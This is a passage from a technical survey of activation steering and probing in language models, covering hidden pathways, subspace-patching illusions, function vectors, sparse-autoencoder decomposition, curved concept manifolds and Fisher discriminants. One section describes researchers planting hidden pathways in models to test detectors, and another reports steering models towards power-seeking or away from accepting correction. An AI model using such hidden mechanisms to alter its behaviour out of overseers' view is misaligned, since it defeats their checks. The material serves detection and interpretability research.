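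A departure is misleading if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the activation h has four numbers and feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if its units sum to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean for A minus the mean for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

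| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both B activations into class A, but through states that no natural A activation has. The outputs alone don't reveal this. The first activation reaches class A only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The second uses unit 1, as the first natural A activation does, but reaches the threshold with a combination of values that no natural A activation has. Checking for normally silent units would therefore detect only the first case.

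Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this example, doing so removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural distribution. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't put that average in class A either. The effect disappears for both steered activations, so we can't tell from this check which of them used the hidden pathway.

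A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in contexts other than the one tested. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. After steering, a signal above 0.75 switches the output from A to C, whereas on real inputs a signal below 1 never produces C. A researcher who tested steering only with weak signals would miss the switch to C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts.

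### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a version of this problem that can occur without nonlinear units. They studied patching along a single direction v, in which the researcher runs the model on a source input and a target input, then changes the target's activation along v to match the source's.

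Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x from input to output.

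Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1. Patching along the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is also 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit is still 1. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant unit turns it into a change in output. Patching along either unit alone would not change the output.

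Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Using DAS, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. It was in the wide inner layer of an MLP, the component of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this part of the model contributed almost nothing to the task. The matrix applied to the inner layer's activations maps many directions to zero, so the layer has many disconnected directions.

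Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test used to identify an illusion. The test removes the part of v that later computation ignores and checks whether the remainder still works. In the copying network, the direction along the third unit is genuine, but the test would reject it because the remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect.

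That figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder is shorter than a unit vector, which weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling restores the full change from 1 to 5 for both the genuine and the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The test can't separate the two directions here in either case, which supports the objection, though the larger output of a real MLP may make them easier to separate.

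Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model completes 91.6 per cent of the sentences correctly, but patching in the MLP layers changed the name as expected in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far patching shifted the logit difference between the names, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

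The two groups also disagree about what to call a real example. Wu and colleagues consider such directions discoveries because they reflect how a network is built. But a network can contain a dormant pathway that it doesn't use on real inputs, so finding one doesn't establish how the model normally represents a concept.

Steering with a mean difference is less prone to this illusion, because a dormant direction has the same value with and without the concept and so contributes nothing to the mean difference. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patching the residual stream, where researchers usually steer, is less prone to the illusion. But a mean difference can still activate a hidden pathway, as it did in the earlier example because the network was nonlinear.

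### Planting pathways to test detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Each planted unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on their test prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of them.

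The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen tried to switch the answer by replacing whole activations, adding up to five times the mean difference, or patching along directions found with DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If an intervention worked only with those units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

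They planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new units, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third drove 64 existing neurons. In all three, at least one unit behaved abnormally when the pathway was active. The fourth drove 128 neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was abnormal.

Some detectors measure how unusual the activation is where the researcher intervenes, and others examine later layers. The main later-layer detector, *hidden-pathway contribution*, reruns the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has on real inputs that produce the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones.

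The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two tasks, with wrong-mechanism successes as positives and genuine successes as negatives.

| Detector | Some unit outside its range | Every unit in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local natural region | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
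| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Hidden-pathway contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving towards natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention was often worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Steering can therefore stay close to the natural distribution without working through the model's usual mechanism.

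The high scores for hidden-pathway contribution should be discounted somewhat, because some of the pathways consist of new units that are silent on real inputs. Holding those units within the range seen on real inputs switches them off, which is almost how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. Pathways that stay within that range are the harder test, and the results on them are mixed. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance.

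Directions found by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models containing any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. On the "is"/"are" task, the share was below 8 per cent in GPT-2 but between 47 and 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent searches for whatever changes the output, and a planted pathway may be easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

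One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations during the search. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the patched activations near natural ones with the intended values, which reduced the distance between the two without lowering accuracy. Liu and Chen instead applied a penalty in the later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when they excluded the directions carrying the genuine signal from the search, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

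Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models, because planted pathways can't be used to estimate how common natural ones are. At most 0.2 per cent of successful mean-difference interventions, and at most 0.8 per cent of successful ordinary DAS interventions, depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The one exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when they excluded the most important directions from the search. About 30 per cent of those successes on "is" and "are" depended on such neurons.

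This is reassuring about mean differences, but only for pathways that take some unit outside its range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of the cases where steering succeeded through the wrong mechanism and some unit left its range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those where none did. The tests also covered only two or three simple language tasks, and they don't establish that steering towards honesty or a personality trait uses the model's normal mechanism.

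### Function vectors and natural changes

Another approach is to compare a steering vector with the change the model itself makes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where they could recognise when the model was genuinely using a representation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They left the token where the model had written this bit unchanged, but edited the activation there to encode the opposite value.

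If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random directions. Changing the next move also changed the model's answer accordingly. The model was therefore computing with the edited state, rather than being pushed towards a fixed answer. Editing along one or two directions was enough to produce the full effect.

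Shih and colleagues then steered the model on the same task with a *function vector*, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Under the first set of rules, the model produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of cases. Only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions they had used for the edit, so the two interventions changed the activation in mostly different ways, although their results were fairly similar.

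Finally, they tested function vectors on two ordinary language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. For each of 64 new prompts per model, they made a correct version with ten worked examples and a shuffled version in which the examples had the wrong answers. The natural change is the difference in activation between the two versions at the last token and the chosen layer. They steered on the shuffled version and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of an alternative. A score of 1 means steering had the same effect as copying the last token's activation from the correct version at the chosen layer and every later one.

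| Intervention at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct version | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector, shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked at that length, but the model's own activation from the correct version had almost no effect. In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the activation the model would normally have at that point.

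If the effect were exactly proportional to the vector's length, shortening the vector by a factor of 77 would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured in Qwen. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, compared with a measured 0.017. The weak effect at natural size is therefore roughly what a linear response predicts, so it is not evidence of a hidden pathway that opens only under large pushes.

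The copied activation may also have failed because the information about the task is spread over several layers and token positions. After a change at one layer, later layers can still read the shuffled examples from the earlier tokens. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the state is represented elsewhere or built up later. They also chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so the factors of 77 and 26 may not be typical. A mean difference added once can't be longer than the natural changes between the examples used to compute it are on average, and is usually shorter because those changes don't all point the same way.

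Further comparisons suggest that the vectors act partly on particular outputs. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect (−0.316 to 0.085), so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three vectors built from other comparisons or another task scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the correct function vector, while a random vector scored 0.175. When Shih and colleagues assigned new labels to the answers, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that steering meant to correct reasoning errors often imposes a general preference for a label. Function vectors also vary with prompt format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that a concept's vector computed from open-ended questions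 is nearly perpendicular to the one computed from multiple-choice questions.

### Looking for concepts inside steering vectors

If a steering vector represents a concept, taking the vector apart should reveal that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders. Ideally, each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary stands for one recognisable concept, so a vector that steers towards a concept should contain the matching feature.

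Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The dictionary feature for the concept was among the vector's 20 strongest in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. Some methods produced vectors that appeared to align with the dictionary, but mainly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, yet were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

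This could mean that the vectors steer without representing their concepts, or that the autoencoder's features represent the concepts badly. Independent evidence supports the second explanation. In *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), a benchmark that supplied some of Shukla's concepts, mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts in Gemma-2 models, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering. Mean differences therefore carry information about these concepts that the autoencoders' features partly miss. A feature that looks meaningful may also steer poorly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a weak relationship between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

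The decomposition can also fail because a typical sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild whole activations only by adding features. A steering vector is often a difference between activations, so representing it may require subtracting some features as well as adding others.

Sparse autoencoders sometimes recover relevant features, although the examples come from informal studies. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes extracting individual "truthful" features from vectors that steer a Phi model towards or away from flattering its user. On a four-option general-knowledge exam, such features responded most strongly to the correct option 56.1 per cent of the time, while the model answered 68.8 per cent of questions correctly. In *Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering*, another forum post, 11 of the 32 features most aligned with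 a neuroticism direction were related to neuroticism. A vector rebuilt from the 32 largest components still steered the model.

Two further experiments would help show whether the steering vector or the test is at fault. The first is a positive control that applies the same top-20 test to activations from texts about each concept. If the matching feature is missing there too, its absence from the steering vector is not evidence against the vector. The second experiment runs the autoencoder on the model's activations after steering. Work described by MATS, a research training programme, uses sparse autoencoders in this way to measure a steering vector's effects. If the concept's feature becomes active in later layers, the vector influences the concept even though decomposing the vector did not reveal that feature.

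The answer may depend on the steering method. For mean differences, the AxBench results make the autoencoder's features a likely cause. Vectors trained by gradient descent are more suspect, because training selects them for their effect on the output, and Liu and Chen found that a similar search readily uses pathways the model doesn't use on real inputs.

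## Concepts that lie on curves

Steering sometimes moves an activation out of the natural distribution because a concept's values lie along a curve, while the steering vector moves the activation in a straight line. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a *representation manifold*. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that models place numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Both groups also tested whether the models used these shapes by writing chosen points on them into the activations.

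A narrow sample can hide such a circle, as the short arc in the first section did. Suppose a model spaces the twelve months evenly around a circle. The January-to-February and February-to-March steps differ in direction by only 30°, a cosine similarity of 0.87. But the April-to-May step is perpendicular to the January-to-February step, and the July-to-August step points opposite to it. A probe trained on January to March would therefore rank July as later than August.

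### Distance along the data

One way to detect a curve is to compare the distance along it with the straight-line distance.

1. Average the activations for each value of the concept over many inputs, which gives one point per value.
2. Draw a smooth curve through the points in order and measure its length between two values.
3. Divide this length by the straight-line distance between the same two points.

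The ratio of the distance along a path to the straight-line distance between its ends is 1 for a straight line. On a circle, it is 1.57 for points on opposite sides but only 1.02 for points 40° apart, so this check also needs data from the full range.

Noise can make a straight line look curved. Suppose eleven values lie one unit apart on a line, but sampling error moves each value's average activation by half a unit in a random direction perpendicular to the line. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each step has a length of about √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.22. The ten steps add up to about 12.2 units, while the endpoints are still only about 10 apart, so the ratio of path length to endpoint distance is about 1.22. Averaging over more examples brings this ratio down towards 1 for a line, but it stays above 1 for a real curve.

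Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, adapted the method to concepts without an ordered set of values, such as power-seeking. They trained networks to compress activations into short codes and then reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they found the shortest path along the reconstructed surface and divided its length by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, and the ratios differed between concepts. Raval and colleagues take this as evidence that the activation spaces are curved.

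However, they measured the path in activation units and the straight line in code units. If a network reconstructed activations by multiplying their codes by 3, the surface would be flat but every ratio would be 3. Differences in the ratio between concepts could also come from differences in scale. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations would fix this.

### Probes for successive values

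Curvature should also show up in probes. A researcher can train a separate probe for each pair of neighbouring values and compare their directions. The directions are parallel if the values lie on a straight line, while on the circle of months each direction is turned 30° from the one before. Retraining each probe on fresh examples shows how much of the turn is noise.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) used *linear field probing*, a related method that Yocum and others proposed in 2025. The method trains a separate probe for each value and studies how the probes' weights change with the value. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and recorded its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predicted probabilities closely matched the true distribution, so the model had inferred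 the distribution's mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread).

They then trained a classifier at each layer to identify the mean from nine options between 300 and 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. Accuracy on new examples was 0.87 at the lowest layer and 0.99 at the highest. The classifier's weight vectors, one per option, changed smoothly with the mean, and they report that the vector for 350 could be interpolated from those for 300 and 400. But a two-way probe trained to tell 300 from 350 transferred only to nearby pairs of means. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature.

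A probe could also transfer only locally if the values lay on a straight line. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325. It labels both 350 and 400 as the higher value, so it is right half the time on that pair, even if it ranks them perfectly. Sarfati and colleagues report accuracy, which can't distinguish this from a change of direction, but AUROC could because it depends only on ranking.

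A classifier that chooses among many values can have weight vectors that turn even when the activations lie on a straight line, so turning weights don't prove curvature either. Suppose the activations are (1, x), which form a straight line as x varies. If the classifier scores each candidate value m by mx − m²/2, the value nearest to x scores highest. The weights for m are (−m²/2, m), which trace a parabola as m varies. The classifier in *The Shape of Beliefs* had no separate constant term, so its weights may have had to turn for the same reason. Two-way probes with a constant term avoid the problem.

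Conversely, probes can be parallel when the data are curved. Sarfati and colleagues describe activations on a helicoid, a surface like a spiral ramp, where the concept depends only on position along one axis. A single direction then reads the concept everywhere. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The network's activations for successive car positions form a loop that brings the two ends of the track close together. A linear probe still recovered the position with an R² of about 0.95, so a good regression probe does not rule out strongly curved activations.

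### Steering the mean of a distribution

Steering can test whether the bend in a curve affects the model's output. The researcher moves the activation between two values of the concept, once in a straight line and once along the fitted curve, and compares the outputs along the two paths.

Sarfati and colleagues steered activations in the last layer of Llama-3.2. They started from activations for a distribution with a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300, aiming for a mean of 500. The mean moved as intended, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. The standard deviation stayed much closer to 100 when they steered along a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means. Steering along the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300 also distorted the distribution. Following the probe weights as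 their direction changed with the mean kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The straight path's failure is surprising at this layer. Apart from normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the activation there, so halfway along the line they are the average of the logits at the ends. If the model's outputs were perfectly normal, the log-probability of a number x would be −(x − 300)²/20,000 at one end and −(x − 700)²/20,000 at the other, leaving out constants. Their average is −(x − 500)²/20,000 plus a constant, which gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so the straight path would have worked.

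One possible explanation is that the model gives very unlikely numbers too much probability. With a mean of 300, the log-probability of 700 should be 8 below the peak. If it were only 5 below, the averaged log-probability at 300 would be just 0.5 lower than at 500, instead of 2 lower, and the distribution would be much wider. The activations would then really lie on a curve, but because of the model's errors about rare numbers, not because the mean itself requires one.

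This model can also produce a wide distribution without steering. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the standard deviation first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. So steering along the curve for a fixed standard deviation preserves the spread but doesn't reproduce the path the model takes when its evidence changes.

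Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of the mean and the standard deviation add up. They fitted one curve for each and combined them to predict the activations for other pairs of values. The predictions were wrong, which they suggest may be due to nonlinear interactions. But addition can fail even when a model has two perfectly linear features. The log-probability of x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

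x·(μ/σ²) − (x²/2)·(1/σ²) + constant.

A model could therefore store μ/σ² along one direction and 1/σ² along another, in which case these two quantities would be the linear features, not the mean and standard deviation. Suppose we start from a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then add the change for a mean of 700 and the change for a standard deviation of 50. The first coordinate becomes 0.07 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.22 instead of the correct 0.28, so the resulting distribution has a mean of 550 instead of 700.

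### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for curves in the activations and outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with an ordered set of answers, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with that answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve, the *activation manifold*, through them. They fitted a second curve, the *behaviour manifold*, in the same way through the model's average output distributions. For days of the week, both curves are loops. The outputs form a loop because the model puts most of the probability on one day and some of the rest on its neighbours.

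They then intervened in both directions. To test how activations affect behaviour, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points between two answers, along either the curve or a straight line. On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, the most probable answer became Wednesday and then Thursday. On straight paths, probability often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

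To go from behaviour to activations, they chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but found a path closer to the activation manifold.

| Measure | Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the behaviour manifold | Curved | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
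| | Straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total departure from natural outputs | Curved | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| | Straight | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match to the activation manifold (R²) | Found by search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| | Straight | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The departure is the sum of the distances from the behaviour manifold at all 50 points, and on average it is 2.8 times as large for straight steering as for curved steering. For weekdays, though, even the straight path has an average distance of only 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap of about 98 per cent with the nearest distribution on the manifold (100 per cent means identical). For ages, the average overlap is about 76 per cent on the straight path and 90 per cent on the curved one. The difference in naturalness therefore matters much more for ages than for weekdays.

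The comparison is also uneven because straight steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the straight path's disadvantage may come from losing that remainder. Running both methods on the same 64 components would show how much.

The search in the other direction has a smaller problem. For months, letters and ages, it penalised activations whose length differed from a value interpolated between the endpoints. A straight line between two points equally far from the origin is closer to the origin in the middle, so this penalty favours paths that bulge outwards. The penalty can't explain the weekdays result, because Wurgaft and colleagues didn't use it there.

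Manifold steering also worked on surfaces. In one task, the model read a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words and learned which words were neighbours. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed either the predicted row or the predicted column and kept the other steady. In the car simulation, straight steering produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while curved steering moved the car smoothly uphill. The activation and behaviour manifolds in that simulation matched almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), but this is weaker evidence because Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "outputs" from distances between activations.

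All these concepts have known values in a known order, and the values appear directly in the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the same approach works for refusal or sycophancy, which have no agreed list of intermediate values to fit a curve through.

### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues tried to steer concepts of this kind without such a list. *Curveball steering* converts each activation into about 20 coordinates that depend on it through polynomials of degree two or three. It adds a mean difference in those coordinates and converts the result back. A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space, whose direction and length vary with the starting activation. The part of the activation that the coordinates don't capture stays the same.

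They compared it with adding an ordinary mean difference in two small models. For the first four concepts below, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For the others, they are increases in a judge model's score out of 100 for free-form answers.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
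|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering did better than straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. Its advantage was mostly on multiple-choice questions, where it did better in seven of eight comparisons. On free-form answers it did better in only three of eight, and it made Llama far less rude than straight steering did. Raval and colleagues suggest that these traits may have a different geometry.

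In Phi, straight steering barely affected the multiple-choice answers, but it raised the free-form scores by at least 61 points. The weak multiple-choice results may therefore be due more to that test's setup than to curved concepts.

Raval and colleagues also found that different clusters of activations needed different straight steering vectors. Answer letters, which made some inputs respond in reverse in experiments by Tan's team, could produce such clusters without any curve. If c is a direction for the behaviour and l is one for "A" over "B", the required change is c + l when "A" is the matching answer and c − l when "B" is. A method that adapts to the input can apply the right change in each case, while a single mean difference averages the two. This could also explain why Curveball did best on multiple-choice questions, although Raval and colleagues didn't test it.

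Their experiment on artificial data was meant to isolate the effect of curvature. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere and made the sphere more curved by shrinking its radius from 100 to 0.5. Curveball's advantage grew with curvature. But the steering strengths stayed the same, so the most curved data also received the largest pushes relative to its size. In this experiment, Curveball also converted steered points back into weighted averages of the training points, so it couldn't overshoot the data by much, while straight steering could. Shrinking a flat dataset by the same factor would show whether curvature matters separately from size.

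### When curved steering works better

Sutter and colleagues (2025) raised a general objection to this kind of evidence. If researchers allow arbitrarily complex maps between activations and concepts, some will fit but reveal nothing about how the model works. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting the manifold to activations from real inputs helps rule out such maps.

That limits where the curve can go, but it doesn't prove that the curve is meaningful. Suppose a model gives each of the letters C, D, E and F its own perpendicular direction and answers with the letter whose coordinate is largest. Along the straight line from C to F, the D and E coordinates stay at zero, so the answer jumps from C to F. A curve through all four points in alphabetical order gives the answers C, D, E, F. A curve through them in the order C, E, D, F would work equally well and would match a behaviour manifold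 fitted in that order. Every feature in this example is linear, and the researcher chose the order.

This example predicts the jumps in straight steering, whereas a flat circle would not. If the model picks the month nearest in angle, the straight line from January to May on a flat circle still passes February, March and April, but closer to the centre. Its midpoint is at March's angle and half the usual radius. The jumps between weekdays therefore suggest that the averages spread over more than two dimensions, as they would if each day also had its own direction. The order of the weekdays and months isn't arbitrary, however, because Wurgaft and colleagues took it from the angles of the activations in their two main dimensions. For letters and ages, they used the known order.

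Even a true circle combines two linear features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, and is curved because real inputs produce only certain combinations of them. Later layers may still use each coordinate linearly. In the cylindrical account by Gao and colleagues, responses to steering similarly vary because concepts overlap, though each has a straight direction. A method such as *MetaSteer*, which learns a different intervention for each context, could also perform better because a concept has several straight directions in different contexts.

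Different explanations for the advantage of curved steering call for different controls.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The researcher imposed the order | Fit the curve without some values and check whether it predicts their activations and answers; repeat with the order shuffled |
| The curved method changed fewer components or used better-sized pushes | Give both methods the same components and the same lengths of push |
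| The map is flexible enough to fit anything | Fix its complexity in advance; fit it to shuffled labels and to an untrained copy of the model |
| The method adapts to the context or answer format | Fit a separate straight vector for each context and format |
| Several linear features produce the curve | Change each coordinate alone and both together, and check whether their effects on the log-odds add up |
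| The steered states use a hidden pathway | Compare activations in later layers with those on real inputs |

Leaving out some values and predicting them from the rest is the most useful of these for an ordered concept. A curve fitted to the other six days of the week can pass near Wednesday's average only if the model's arrangement of the days is regular enough to predict it. In the example with perpendicular letters, a curve fitted without D would pass nowhere near D, because the other three letters carry no information about D's direction. The interpolated probe for a mean of 350 is a step towards such a test, but it tests how a probe reads the mean, not where the activations lie.

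The additivity test checks whether the later layers use the two coordinates separately or together. If the coordinates' effects on the log-odds are additive even at points off the circle, the later layers use them as two linear features, and the circle only describes which combinations occur naturally. If the effects aren't additive and the output depends on the angle instead, the later layers use the coordinates together. Like the earlier test of additive effects, this one is informative only well before the last layer.

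## Why the best probe and the best steering direction differ

The same vector is rarely best for both probing and steering, even when the concept is perfectly linear. A good probe separates examples with the concept from examples without it, so it has to cancel out whatever else varies among them. Steering well requires changing the activation so that the rest of the model responds as if the concept had changed. A direction can therefore detect a concept well but steer it badly, as Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression directions did for truth.

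### The best direction for reading

Suppose the activations with the concept and those without it are spread in the same way around their own averages. Let Δμ be the mean difference before scaling, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each group, which records how much each entry of h varies and how the entries vary together. With probe weights w, the average scores of the two groups are w·Δμ apart, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The ratio of the two measures how well the probe separates the groups:

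d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. To find the weights with the highest d′, we set the derivative of its logarithm to zero:

Δμ/(w·Δμ) − Σw/(wᵀΣw) = 0

Both denominators are single numbers, so Σw must be a multiple of Δμ, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the *Fisher discriminant*. It has the same direction as Δμ if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise it shifts weight away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, and it can give a negative weight to an entry that the concept raises. With enough data of this kind, logistic regression finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant.

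### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a *pattern*, the way the signal appears in them. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second sensor records only the noise. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). But if the signal rises by 1, only the first reading changes, so the pattern is (1, 0). Anyone who read the filter as a map of the signal would think both sensors were equally important, although the second records none of the signal. For the same reason, a surgeon can't rely on a filter to find where a brain process originates.

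We convert a filter w into its pattern by multiplying it by Σ_h, the covariance matrix of all the activations. Each entry of Σ_h·w is the covariance between one entry of h and the probe's score, so it measures how that entry varies with the score on real inputs. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies this conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder.

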